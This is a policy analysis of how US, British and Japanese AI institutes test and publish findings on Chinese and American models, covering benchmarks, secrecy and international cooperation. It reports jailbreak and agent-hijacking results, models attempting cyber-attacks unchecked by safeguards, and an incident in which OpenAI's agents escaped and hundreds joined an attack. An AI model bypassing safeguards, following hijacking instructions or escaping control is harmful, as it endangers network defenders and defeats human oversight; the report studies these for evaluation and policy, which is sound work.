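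The models differed much more in their safeguards. When evaluators used a common jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's training to refuse, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. AI agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones did.

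Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Tom's Hardware pointed out that the centre had not tested DeepSeek's newest model, V3.2. This is a fair reason to be cautious about the word "dominates", but a weak criticism of the evaluators, since DeepSeek had only just released the model.

American evaluators were interested in DeepSeek before the Action Plan. A former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department recalls in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that the institute tested R1 within a week of its release in January 2025. The results then stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do. If that account is right, the plan mainly affected publication.

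The report on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was more favourable. CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. It beat Opus 4 on both mathematics tests, and on one it had the highest score of any model in the comparison. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, it scored 40 per cent and GPT-5 scored 73.5 per cent.

CAISI described the new model as only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. The two models tied on Cybench, but the gain is hard to call modest on CVE-Bench, the other hacking test, where the score rose from 36.7 to 50.5 per cent.

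### How the centre measures a lag

In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) expressed the gap between the two countries in months. The method, which comes from school testing, treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>). When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. CAISI estimated all the abilities and difficulties together from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It put the abilities on a scale like that of chess ratings, where an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

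DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5 has about a 93 per cent chance of solving a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of only two months.

The disagreement comes largely from the choice of tests. On three mathematics contests and a science test that anyone can obtain, V4 Pro came within six points of GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a software test that the centre wrote and keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. A suite of only mathematics and science tests would have shown hardly any lag.

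The same report found that V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the nearest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks, a result American industry would not have wanted. In September 2025 the centre had reported the opposite about DeepSeek, based on one American model that cost 35 per cent less on average.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also has mixed findings. Publicly known hijacking attacks never succeeded against GLM-5.2, a result that a centre writing propaganda would probably have left out. The model also refused most openly malicious hacking requests. But it never refused to work on exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) when the request had no obviously malicious purpose, and it answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did.

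### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 through its own service and promised the weights by 27 July. The day after the release, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of building web pages. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the White House, warned that the United States was in danger of losing the AI race. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) describes how that warning supported an argument for light regulation.

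That same day the centre published its assessment of GLM-5.2, which it had completed on 8 July, according to CAISI (2026). The joint report on K3 followed six days later. In June the administration had reportedly stopped the centre from publishing model assessments, but this evidently did not prevent reports on Chinese models.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. The first, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University and uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches in turning a flaw into a working exploit. The second is the 32-step simulated corporate network on which UK AISI had tested Mythos Preview in the spring.

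| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Full exploits, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Simulated network completed, out of 10 attempts | 1 | – | 6 and 7 for the two best |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes the charts that show the American ExploitBench average and GLM-5.2's lack of full exploits. Step 17 is also less than halfway in practice because, as TechInformed explains, the later steps take longer and need more specialised knowledge.

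The two institutes called their assessment preliminary and said that the way Moonshot hosted K3 had limited which tests they could run. They based their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, so it was less certain than their estimates for other models. The simulated network had no defenders, did not penalise behaviour that would set off alarms, and was deliberately built with a way through.

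They also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. From its one complete run, they concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if told to and given access to them.

Lutnick presented the report as good news. In a social media post, he said it showed that Kimi K3 remained behind America's leading models, and that the United States led in frontier AI because it was home to "the greatest innovators and technologists the world has ever seen". His claim about Kimi K3 was true of hacking, but the institutes had tested nothing else, so their joint report couldn't settle questions about general ability or building web pages, the subjects of Axios's story.

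Hacking may even be K3's weakest skill. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the answers of Anthropic's Fable, a practice called distillation. The Decoder suggests this could explain the results. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so a model trained on Fable's answers would have seen many good examples of programming but few of hacking. If so, testing only hacking exaggerates how far K3 trails the best American models. This is only a hypothesis, and the institutes had ordinary reasons to test hacking first.

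Lutnick's post also left out the more worrying result. K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone would soon be able to download, had completed the simulated network only a few months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. That would worry someone defending a hospital's computers, whatever K3's rank.

Much of this argument was between Americans. Sacks cited K3 as evidence that the lead was in danger, while Lutnick cited the report as evidence that it was safe. In an interview with Froman, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations contrasted the joint report with Moonshot's claim to have matched the best American models. Lutnick's post made a claim about international rank, as competition for prestige would lead one to expect, but the evaluators' own text does not support reading the whole exercise as a competition for prestige.

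A month later the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards. The American centre also tested GLM-5.3, which scored about 9.8 out of 16 on ExploitBench, or 61 per cent, nearly twice K3's score.

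### Do the methods favour American models?

Private tests are the easiest part of the design to distrust, because outsiders cannot check them. The centre has a good reason to use them, though. A model may have been trained on a public test's questions and answers, in which case a high score would be weak evidence of its ability. As precautions with V4 Pro, the centre also committed to a set of benchmarks before it saw the results, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to make sure it was running the model properly. One of the two private tests, a set of abstract puzzles, came from an outside body, the ARC Prize Foundation. V4 Pro scored 46 per cent on it and GPT-5.5 scored 79 per cent, about the same gap as on the centre's own private test.

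A less obvious problem is how the centre sets up the American models. When it compared their abilities with GLM-5.2's, it switched off their outer safeguards, such as filters, to avoid refusals. When it compared safeguards, it switched these back on, because the public gets the models that way. GLM-5.2 ran without any added safeguards both times, as it would for someone who downloaded it.

Each choice makes sense for its own question, and each raises the American result. No single version of the American models is both the best at hacking and the most careful about helping hackers, though a reader who puts the two halves together will think so. A criminal with an ordinary subscription gets the careful version, so a weaker Chinese model that never refuses could be more useful to them. The centre discloses these settings and warns that Z.ai's own service might perform differently from the copy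 it tested.

Japan's institute showed that test settings can greatly change a model's score. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report, GLM-5.3 scored only 0.61 out of 16 on the institute's first run of ExploitBench, well below the older GLM-5.2. The evaluators found in the logs that the model had never submitted its work for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings, mostly to do with passing the model's earlier reasoning back to it, and the model scored 8.34 on the second run.

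| Model | Japan, first run | Japan, corrected | American centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 4% | 52% | 61% |
| GLM-5.2 | 18% | 21% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33% | Not rerun | 38% |

The Japanese institute published both figures and explained the mistake. An institute that wanted to show China trailing could have published only the first, without inventing any data.

The American figure for GLM-5.3 is higher than both the corrected Japanese figure and the 8.70 points (54 per cent) that Z.ai claimed for its own model. The comparison with Japan is not quite fair, because the American centre took the best of three attempts at each task and Japan allowed one. Still, a centre trying to make Chinese models look weak would not choose a method that produces higher scores than their developers claim.

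### Reasons to test Chinese models

Most of the leading Chinese models have open weights. The American centre could therefore download GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and run it on servers it controlled, without negotiating an agreement with Z.ai or promising confidentiality.

Chinese companies also publish little about safety themselves. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 releases from nine Chinese developers. Only 31 had a published safety result that could be matched to the model, and only nine had one by launch day. The companies may have tested more in private, but buyers and governments cannot use results they haven't seen. Z.ai published no results of its own on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards.

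These reasons would hold even without national rivalry, but they do not explain everything. OpenAI's gpt-oss is also an open-weight model, and in its first month people downloaded it more than 20 times as often as Kimi K2 Thinking. The centre tested gpt-oss in 2025, but only as a comparison for Chinese models. If the centre chose which models to report on by openness or number of users, gpt-oss would have had its own report.

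The Kimi K3 report is another awkward case, because the institutes published it four days before the promised release of the weights. AISI, the British institute, had said in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published the same month, that it would test K3 once the weights were public. Something made the joint assessment more urgent, and the timing fits two explanations. It may have been the headlines about America's lost lead, or it may have been that nobody can recall weights after release, which makes a warning more useful beforehand.

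The government tests American models as well. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* describes how the leading companies agreed to supply, before release, versions with few or no safeguards. Few of the results are public, apart from American scores in reports about Chinese models. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, for instance, Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent. If the centre published according to how dangerous each model is, it would have given Mythos Preview the longer report.

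The change of government explains part of this. The American and British institutes published joint assessments of American models before release under President Biden, but the assessments published under President Trump have been of Chinese models. Fear of Chinese technology can explain why the centre tests Chinese models, and the access agreements may partly explain why it hasn't published assessments of American ones. But the Action Plan's political test is part of a contest between two systems of government, and Lutnick used both the DeepSeek and the Kimi K3 results to claim a national lead.

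### How Britain and Japan choose

UK AISI's best-known recent tests are of American models. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had measured. Digital Today reports average success rates of 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview and 71.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 on the institute's hardest tasks. The institute published these worrying findings even though the models came from Britain's closest ally.

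UK AISI's choice of models does not show whether it was motivated by security or prestige. The two models were the most capable at hacking of any available, which is a good security reason to test them. But Mythos Preview was also widely discussed and few outsiders could use it, so early access let UK AISI report findings that other governments could not.

The former State Department official sees a bias in the other direction, writing that UK AISI's publications covered only American systems until 2026 and that much of the AI policy community had given China "a free pass". The criticism is fair about publications, but UK AISI had been testing open-weight models internally since at least 2025 without publishing the comparison.

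In July 2026, the institute tested two models that the Americans had also tested, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It picked them because each was a candidate for the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated network with 32 steps, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute gave the network comparison less weight because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

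The American charts have one line for the United States and one for China, whereas the British study divides models into open and closed and never mentions China in its text. It treats the gap between the two groups as the time defenders have to prepare before an ability they have seen in closed models becomes available to anyone, without safeguards. It also compares the cost of a long attack on the simulated network, which was roughly $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over a dollar with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

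Those numbers would be useful to UK AISI even without national rivalry, because an American or French open-weight model with the same abilities would raise the same problem. But the joint report on Kimi K3 compares "U.S. and PRC models", which is closer to the American style, so working with Washington did affect how British results were presented to the public.

Japan has also chosen which models to test by their openness and ability. In early October 2026 its institute compared GLM-5.2 with two of Anthropic's models and concluded that the ability to write advanced exploits had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. By then Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, and reports of its hacking ability were circulating. The institute tested the new model and had to revise its assessment within the month. GLM-5.3 reached the most advanced stage on eight of the 41 tasks, GLM-5.2 on none and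 Opus 4.8 on one.

The Japanese evaluators then proposed that companies' security staff use such results, along with existing warnings about software flaws, to help decide which flaws to fix first. They had not tested whether this improves decisions, and they cautioned that GLM-5.3's training data might have included published solutions to the flaws. They spent half the report on how companies could prioritize fixes, which a country more concerned with its place in the AI race would have had little reason to do.

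### Subjects that have dropped out

Only the first two American assessments included the political test that the Action Plan demanded. The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covers hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The GLM-5.2 report adds safeguards and hijacking but has no section on censorship, and the Kimi K3 report covers only hacking. Khanna has asked the Commerce Department whether the centre will test political content again.

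If rivalry alone decided the subjects, the test for Communist Party talking points should have been the last one dropped, because Chinese models ought to look worst on it. However, its results had become less convenient. Kimi K2 Thinking went along with about 26 per cent of the talking points in Chinese, but only 7 per cent in English and fewer still in Spanish and Arabic. These figures do not fit the former State Department official's claim that the centre has found this alignment deepening with every new Chinese model and in every language.

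The jump in hacking ability in April 2026 offers a simpler explanation. A small centre with one new danger to measure may have assigned its staff to that work. That would fit the security motive better than the prestige one, though no official has given it as the reason.

Private evaluators now do some of the testing. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) describes how the testing company Vals AI put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models in several languages. The answers varied more than the common view of Chinese censorship would suggest. GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes" when asked in English whether China violates human rights.

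Social bias has received even less attention, because neither the British nor the American institute's mandate now includes it. The Action Plan's political test is designed to detect one government's opinions and would miss most other kinds of slant. If GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 both judged job applicants differently based on their names, probably none of the six American assessments would have detected it.

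## Who decides what the institutes publish?

According to press reports, White House officials have since June 2026 restricted what the American centre may publish about the models it tests. UK AISI publishes far more, including findings that embarrass American companies and the institute itself, though companies and ministers can limit what it releases. As recently as December 2024, the two institutes were still publishing joint assessments of American models.

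### A classified process

Between September 2025 and 1 May 2026, the American centre, then called CAISI, published two reports on DeepSeek's models and one on Kimi K2 Thinking. On 5 May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test more American models before release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Howard Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan.

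The Commerce Department soon took the announcement off its website. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*, citing Reuters, reports that the link began returning an error message. NIST had already emailed the text to its subscribers, so deleting the page concealed little. But the deletion suggests that people above the centre were deciding what the public could read about its work with companies.

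On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. It also set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government up to 30 days with a powerful model before releasing it to other "trusted partners". Under the text in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA design the classified process. They consult several bodies, including the Commerce Department through NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI.

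Agencies may share the classified assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", but the order has no provision for sharing them with anyone else. The order mainly affected publication by giving the most sensitive tests to an intelligence agency, which normally keeps results secret, although a standards agency that normally publishes its results was already doing similar work.

The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) questions whether the chosen agencies can do the job. CISA had lost a third of its staff, and the Treasury knows about threats to banks but has little expertise in AI. If that is right, secrecy does extra harm here, because outsiders cannot spot an inexperienced tester's mistakes.

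### The order to stop

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect. The centre would go on testing models and working with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. The instruction came amid growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyber-attacks or make biological weapons.

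The wording of the instruction is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it covered every model or only those that companies had supplied in confidence.

Two members of Congress objected, for different reasons. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser to let the centre publish "to the extent possible", in a letter released on 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that open findings help American researchers and testing companies, and that the DeepSeek reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He welcomed the NSA's involvement and wanted it to work with the centre.

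The order lets the NSA's director decide which models are covered, but it does not say who decides what "as appropriate" means for sharing assessments. Budd also wrote that the order let the director decide when to share them, which the text does not make clear.

Ro Khanna, the Democrat who also asked Lutnick about the centre's leadership, was more concerned with propaganda. In his letter of 13 August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026), he complained that the centre had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. He asked why officials had blocked its reports and removed the page about testing agreements, and requested answers by 1 September.

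The June halt cannot explain the missing propaganda findings, because the centre had already left the subject out of its 1 May report. Khanna also wrote of a "refusal to publish findings", which assumes that findings exist. The centre may have run the political tests and withheld the results, or it may have stopped running them.

In their letters, neither member specifically asks for results on American models. Both treat the centre's reports partly as a way to expose Chinese technology, so the White House could accept their objections without the centre's publications becoming more balanced.

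### The reports that came out anyway

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July and its joint report with UK AISI on Kimi K3 six days later. By October it had released results for GLM-5.3. The centre published as many assessments of particular models in the few months after the halt as in the nine months before. In November the Associated Press reported, in the story ABC News carried, that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". That is too broad, although it is a fair description of the centre's public output on American models.

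Officials may have allowed these exceptions because the reports made the United States look good, and Lutnick did use the Kimi K3 results to claim a national lead. Confidentiality could also explain them. American companies share unreleased models under confidentiality terms, while the centre can test most Chinese models without anyone's permission, so it can publish those results without breaking an agreement. For Kimi K3, UK AISI could also have published its own results, and an American refusal might only have removed the centre's name from the report. This last explanation does not apply to the GLM-5.2 report, which had no British partner.

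The halt may also have been temporary. The Journal had described a pause while agencies carried out the order. But the agencies had until 1 August to finish the testing process, and both July reports appeared before then.

The reports include hacking scores for Mythos Preview and other American models as a yardstick for the Chinese ones, which is hard to reconcile with a blanket fear of revealing what American models can do. If revealing those scores were dangerous, it would be as dangerous in a report about GLM-5.2 as in one about the American models. The reports do leave out detailed accounts of the American models' weaknesses, such as methods that get past their safeguards. Officials might withhold these to protect security, the companies or the country's image.

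This resembles the invented case of an institute that hides a bad result about a domestic model and publishes one about a foreign model. When prestige and security were the only explanations considered, the probability of prestige was 83 per cent. Suppose confidentiality is a third explanation, equally likely at the outset, and would produce this pattern nine times in ten. The probability of prestige then falls to 33 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show how much the conclusion depends on a confidentiality agreement that outsiders cannot read.

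An American open-weight model would be a better test, since no such agreement applies. The centre's 2025 decision to use OpenAI's gpt-oss only for comparison is therefore better evidence of national rivalry than anything it published or withheld after June.

### The framework and the lawsuit

The government finished the voluntary framework on time but did not release it. On 3 August an unnamed White House official acknowledged that it was not classified, but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that officials would show the details only to participating companies. The order did not require them to publish it. Allied governments did not know whether they could qualify as trusted partners and get early access to American models.

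Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records. It sued four agencies on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) asks for the framework's text, the names of participants, the terms of participation and the legal basis, but not for the classified benchmarks or the thresholds that determine which models are covered.

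Protect Democracy contrasts the government's secrecy with the response to the escape of OpenAI's agents in July. OpenAI published a 37-page report within about six weeks. On the same day, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research released an analysis of about 1,300 transcripts, which found that some 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Other developers could use those accounts to look for the same failure in their own systems. But the group argues that outside evaluators cannot tell whether the government's framework tests for that failure, or whether their own precautions conflict with federal requirements.

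Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, goes further and argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. This overstates the order, which expressly creates no licensing requirement, but it is more persuasive as a description of the government's conduct as a whole. On 12 June the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models worldwide within 90 minutes, and companies deciding whether to join a "voluntary" scheme would have remembered that.

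Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported on 9 September that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had written to the White House seeking the release of its AI framework. The next day, CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished.

The first records arrived within two weeks of the lawsuit. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the White House science office released 132 pages but blacked out nearly everything except the names of some officials involved. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

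That refusal came in a letter of 30 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld them all. The framework, dated 31 July, and a draft executive order are seven pages each. The other 28 records are mostly emails telling AI companies which trusted partners may use a model before release.

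In the letter, the government claims that releasing the material could cause "grave damage to national security" and relies partly on the law's first exemption, which covers only properly classified information. But in August the official had described the framework as unclassified. The government may have classified it later, or the official may have been wrong. A judge could require an explanation, but Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's reasons by 6 November.

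The government has a stronger argument for withholding the partners' names than for withholding seven pages of procedure, at least if the tests and thresholds are in separate classified documents. It says the names come from the companies' confidential customer lists. Publishing the names of organisations with early access would also show hackers where to look for an unreleased model.

Keeping the framework secret also suggests that prestige was not the motive. In 2025 Lutnick had told the centre to secure American "dominance" of international standards, but other governments cannot adopt rules they have not read. A government seeking recognition for its testing system would have had good reason to publish the framework and invite others to copy it. Fear of misuse, deference to companies and a wish to keep control over releases all explain the secrecy better.

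By November, the government had not publicly explained the halt. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. Its statement mentioned a new "Super Intelligence Force" and a risk report that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers. In September, Trump had asked companies for "tremendous self-policing", but his administration had not said how it would check on them.

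The government has been more open about methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces the centre's draft guidance on uplift, which is public. Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) reports that in July NIST also launched a separate platform to grade models in selected areas.

### How Britain publishes

UK AISI has no single rule about naming the models it tests. In May 2024 it published results for five models identified only by colours. By the end of that year it was naming models in joint reports with its American counterpart, and in spring 2026 it named Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 when it reported their jump in hacking ability.

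Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 takes the pooled approach, drawing on two years of tests of more than 30 models and mostly describing trends without saying which company's model did what. For example, it reports that the institute had found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested, although this was taking longer on some newer models. A minister can learn from this that no safeguard is reliable, but it is much less useful to a hospital choosing between two products.

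Pooling results without naming the models makes it easier for companies to cooperate, because no single developer has to answer for a bad result. It also makes the report less useful for national rivalry, because readers cannot use unnamed models to rank countries.

Other British findings reach the public only through system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and weaknesses. The weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic credited UK AISI with finding in 2026 appeared in these cards. Readers cannot compare a company's card with what the institute originally reported.

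The institute keeps some results private for long periods, as it did with its comparison of open and closed models. No public evidence shows whether caution, other priorities or a staff shortage caused the delay.

In August 2026, UK AISI also disclosed a failure of its own, a hacking-test incident, and published the results of its investigation. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that existing security measures and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented this incident and those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

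The disclosure is good evidence of the institute's credibility, because an institute that cared only about its reputation would have preferred to keep the incident quiet. It is weaker evidence that Britain was indifferent to its image. Silence was risky because people outside the institute had been affected and might have spoken up, and an admission was less damaging after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their own incidents in July. A country that wants to lead on AI safety also gains from being seen to admit mistakes.

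The two bodies' known output for 2026 differs more in subject than in quality:

| Published in 2026 | UK AISI | The US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Findings on named American models | Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, among others | Only as comparisons for Chinese models |
| Findings on named Chinese models | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Kimi K3 with the US centre | DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3, and Kimi K3 with UK AISI |
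| Trends | Length of hacking tasks; lag of open-weight models | Lag of Chinese models |
| Guidance | Technical practices for developers | Measuring uplift; preparing for incidents |
| Failures in its own testing | One incident | None disclosed |
| Warnings to political leaders | Letter to the Prime Minister | None public |

Daws (2026) reported in October, in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, that the British guidance deals with gaps in how companies train and evaluate frontier models. The American centre may have had no testing failure to disclose, and it may have warned the president in private. Its much smaller budget also helps explain why it publishes less, but not why it has published assessments only of Chinese models when it tests American ones too.

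### Who can stop a report

Companies have the most obvious reason to block a report, but it is unclear whether their contracts let them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that NIST's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave the agency access to new models but did not provide for public transparency. According to Executive Order 14409, government access under the new framework will come with nondisclosure requirements. The full terms are not public in either country, so outsiders do not know whether a developer can veto a finished report or only ask the institute to remove certain details.

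A company hardly needs a written veto, because it can refuse to supply its next model. This threat gives an institute a reason to soften a report before anyone complains. The threat doesn't work with an open-weight model, which may be part of the reason both institutes write so freely about GLM-5.2.

Governments can intervene in publication at several points. In the United States, the centre answers to NIST, which answers to the Commerce Department, which answers to the president. The June halt shows that the White House can stop a report. A former official's account of the DeepSeek R1 tests suggests that the department's leaders can delay one for months by failing to decide. The NSA can also keep results from the public by classifying them.

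British ministers have similar power over their institute, which is part of the government. There is no publicly known case of ministers using that power to suppress a finding, though successful suppression would be hard to detect. Prime Minister Andy Burnham chose to publish the directors' letter about loss of control, but another prime minister could withhold such a letter.

The US government also has some power over what UK AISI can publish. In September, the White House asked American companies to hold back new models from UK AISI, which delayed any British findings about those models. The delay lasted only 17 days, but companies can release a model within days of testing, so even a short delay may mean that a warning comes after the release.

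### What should stay secret

The best argument for secrecy concerns operational detail. A report that explains how to get past a model's safeguards, or how a model turned a software flaw into an attack, could help someone do the same. Developers can train on published test questions, and if the exact threshold for a "covered frontier model" were published, a company could design a model to score just below it. Criminals can learn which model to try even from a bare ranking of models by hacking skill.

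The other strong reason to withhold findings is to keep access to models. If an institute lost early access to the next three models because it published one damaging report, the public might end up knowing less, and the government would lose its chance to have problems fixed before release. An institute can persuade a company to fix a flaw privately, and it may be right to publish nothing until the flaw is fixed.

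But the Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems could make those details a target for attackers.

The first argument for openness is that it helps catch errors. Japan's institute caught its own mistake in testing GLM-5.3, but when an institute publishes its settings, others can catch mistakes too. Fewer people can check a secret benchmark run by agencies new to the work.

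Jake Taylor, who set up CAISI according to his author biography, argues for openness of this kind in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026). He calls for regular testing against public safety benchmarks that people can interpret, and warns that AI's capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to check them. Taylor now runs an AI company and may have a commercial interest in the subject, but his point about checking does not depend on it.

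Defenders benefit from publication too. UK AISI's estimate of how long defenders have before open-weight models catch up gives attackers little that they couldn't learn by trying the models. Narayan also used the institute's published figures on hacking tasks to explain to Parliament why the government needed new defences.

Both arguments can be right because they apply to different material. The joint report on Kimi K3 gave scores, described the limits of the tests and warned that the safeguards had failed, without giving instructions for an attack. The American centre could report on American models in the same way once developers had fixed the worst flaws. The reasons for secrecy are strongest for the classified benchmarks, reasonable for the partners' names and weakest for the framework, which tells companies how to take part and, if published, would help outsiders judge whether the process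 is fair.

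## What has the international network agreed, and why did it drop "safety"?

The Network's ten members (nine countries and the European Union) have agreed on a good deal about how to test AI models, but the agreements are not binding and do not commit any government to act if a model does badly. In December 2025 the members removed "safety" from the Network's name, and Britain became its coordinator. The word had probably become a problem for the US government, though the members had worked mainly on measurement methods from the start.

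### Four documents

| Document | What members set out | Strength of the wording | Purpose they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of Intent, Seoul, May 2024 | Found a network; perhaps share information about models, monitor incidents and build tests together | "Shared ambition"; steps that "may include" | Advance the science of AI safety |
| Mission statement, San Francisco, November 2024 | Cooperate on research, testing, guidance and inclusion | "We plan"; "as appropriate" | Understand the risks of advanced AI and minimise harm |
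| Announcement after San Diego, December 2025 | New name, British coordinator, more attention to measurement | A renewed "shared focus" | Keep measurement up with the technology; build the trust that adoption needs |
| Best-practice document, Seoul, July 2026 | Advice on automated tests | Evaluators "should" | Help outside evaluators support "trusted adoption" |

The most ambitious ideas appeared first, in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). In it, ten countries and the EU raised the possibility of sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, and of monitoring harmful incidents. Six months later, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes left incident monitoring out of their mission statement. They also replaced information about models with results from their own evaluations, which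 an institute can edit before sharing.

At the San Francisco meeting, members also agreed that risk assessments should have six qualities, including transparency and reproducibility. They announced more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated images, sound and text. According to figures in NIST's fact sheet on the launch, about $7 million of this came from the American, Australian and South Korean governments, and the rest from philanthropies and a fund backed partly by AI companies. The San Diego announcement and those of 2026 included no new money.

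In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement from San Diego in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and report how uncertain their results are. Few evaluators would object to any of this, and the members left harder questions open, including what to keep secret and what to test first when money is short.

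The longest text from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a manual for evaluators outside government. It explains how to choose an existing test, check whether a model may have seen the answers in training, get the model's best performance, and find faults in the evaluator's own code. It covers only tests that a computer grades, and mostly tests of ability. It excludes tests of safeguards, of AI agents, of how a model tends to behave, and of how much a model helps a person do harm.

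Those excluded subjects make up much of what the British and American institutes do. The members said they left them out because new evaluators are likely to begin with automated tests. They also warned that automation can push evaluators towards measuring whatever a machine can easily score instead of what they want to know. Ten governments that need a consensus face similar pressure, because they can agree more easily on how to grade a multiple-choice test than on how dangerous a model is.

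### The joint tests

| Results presented | Led by | Models | Subjects | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading, multilingual ability | 14, in one test |
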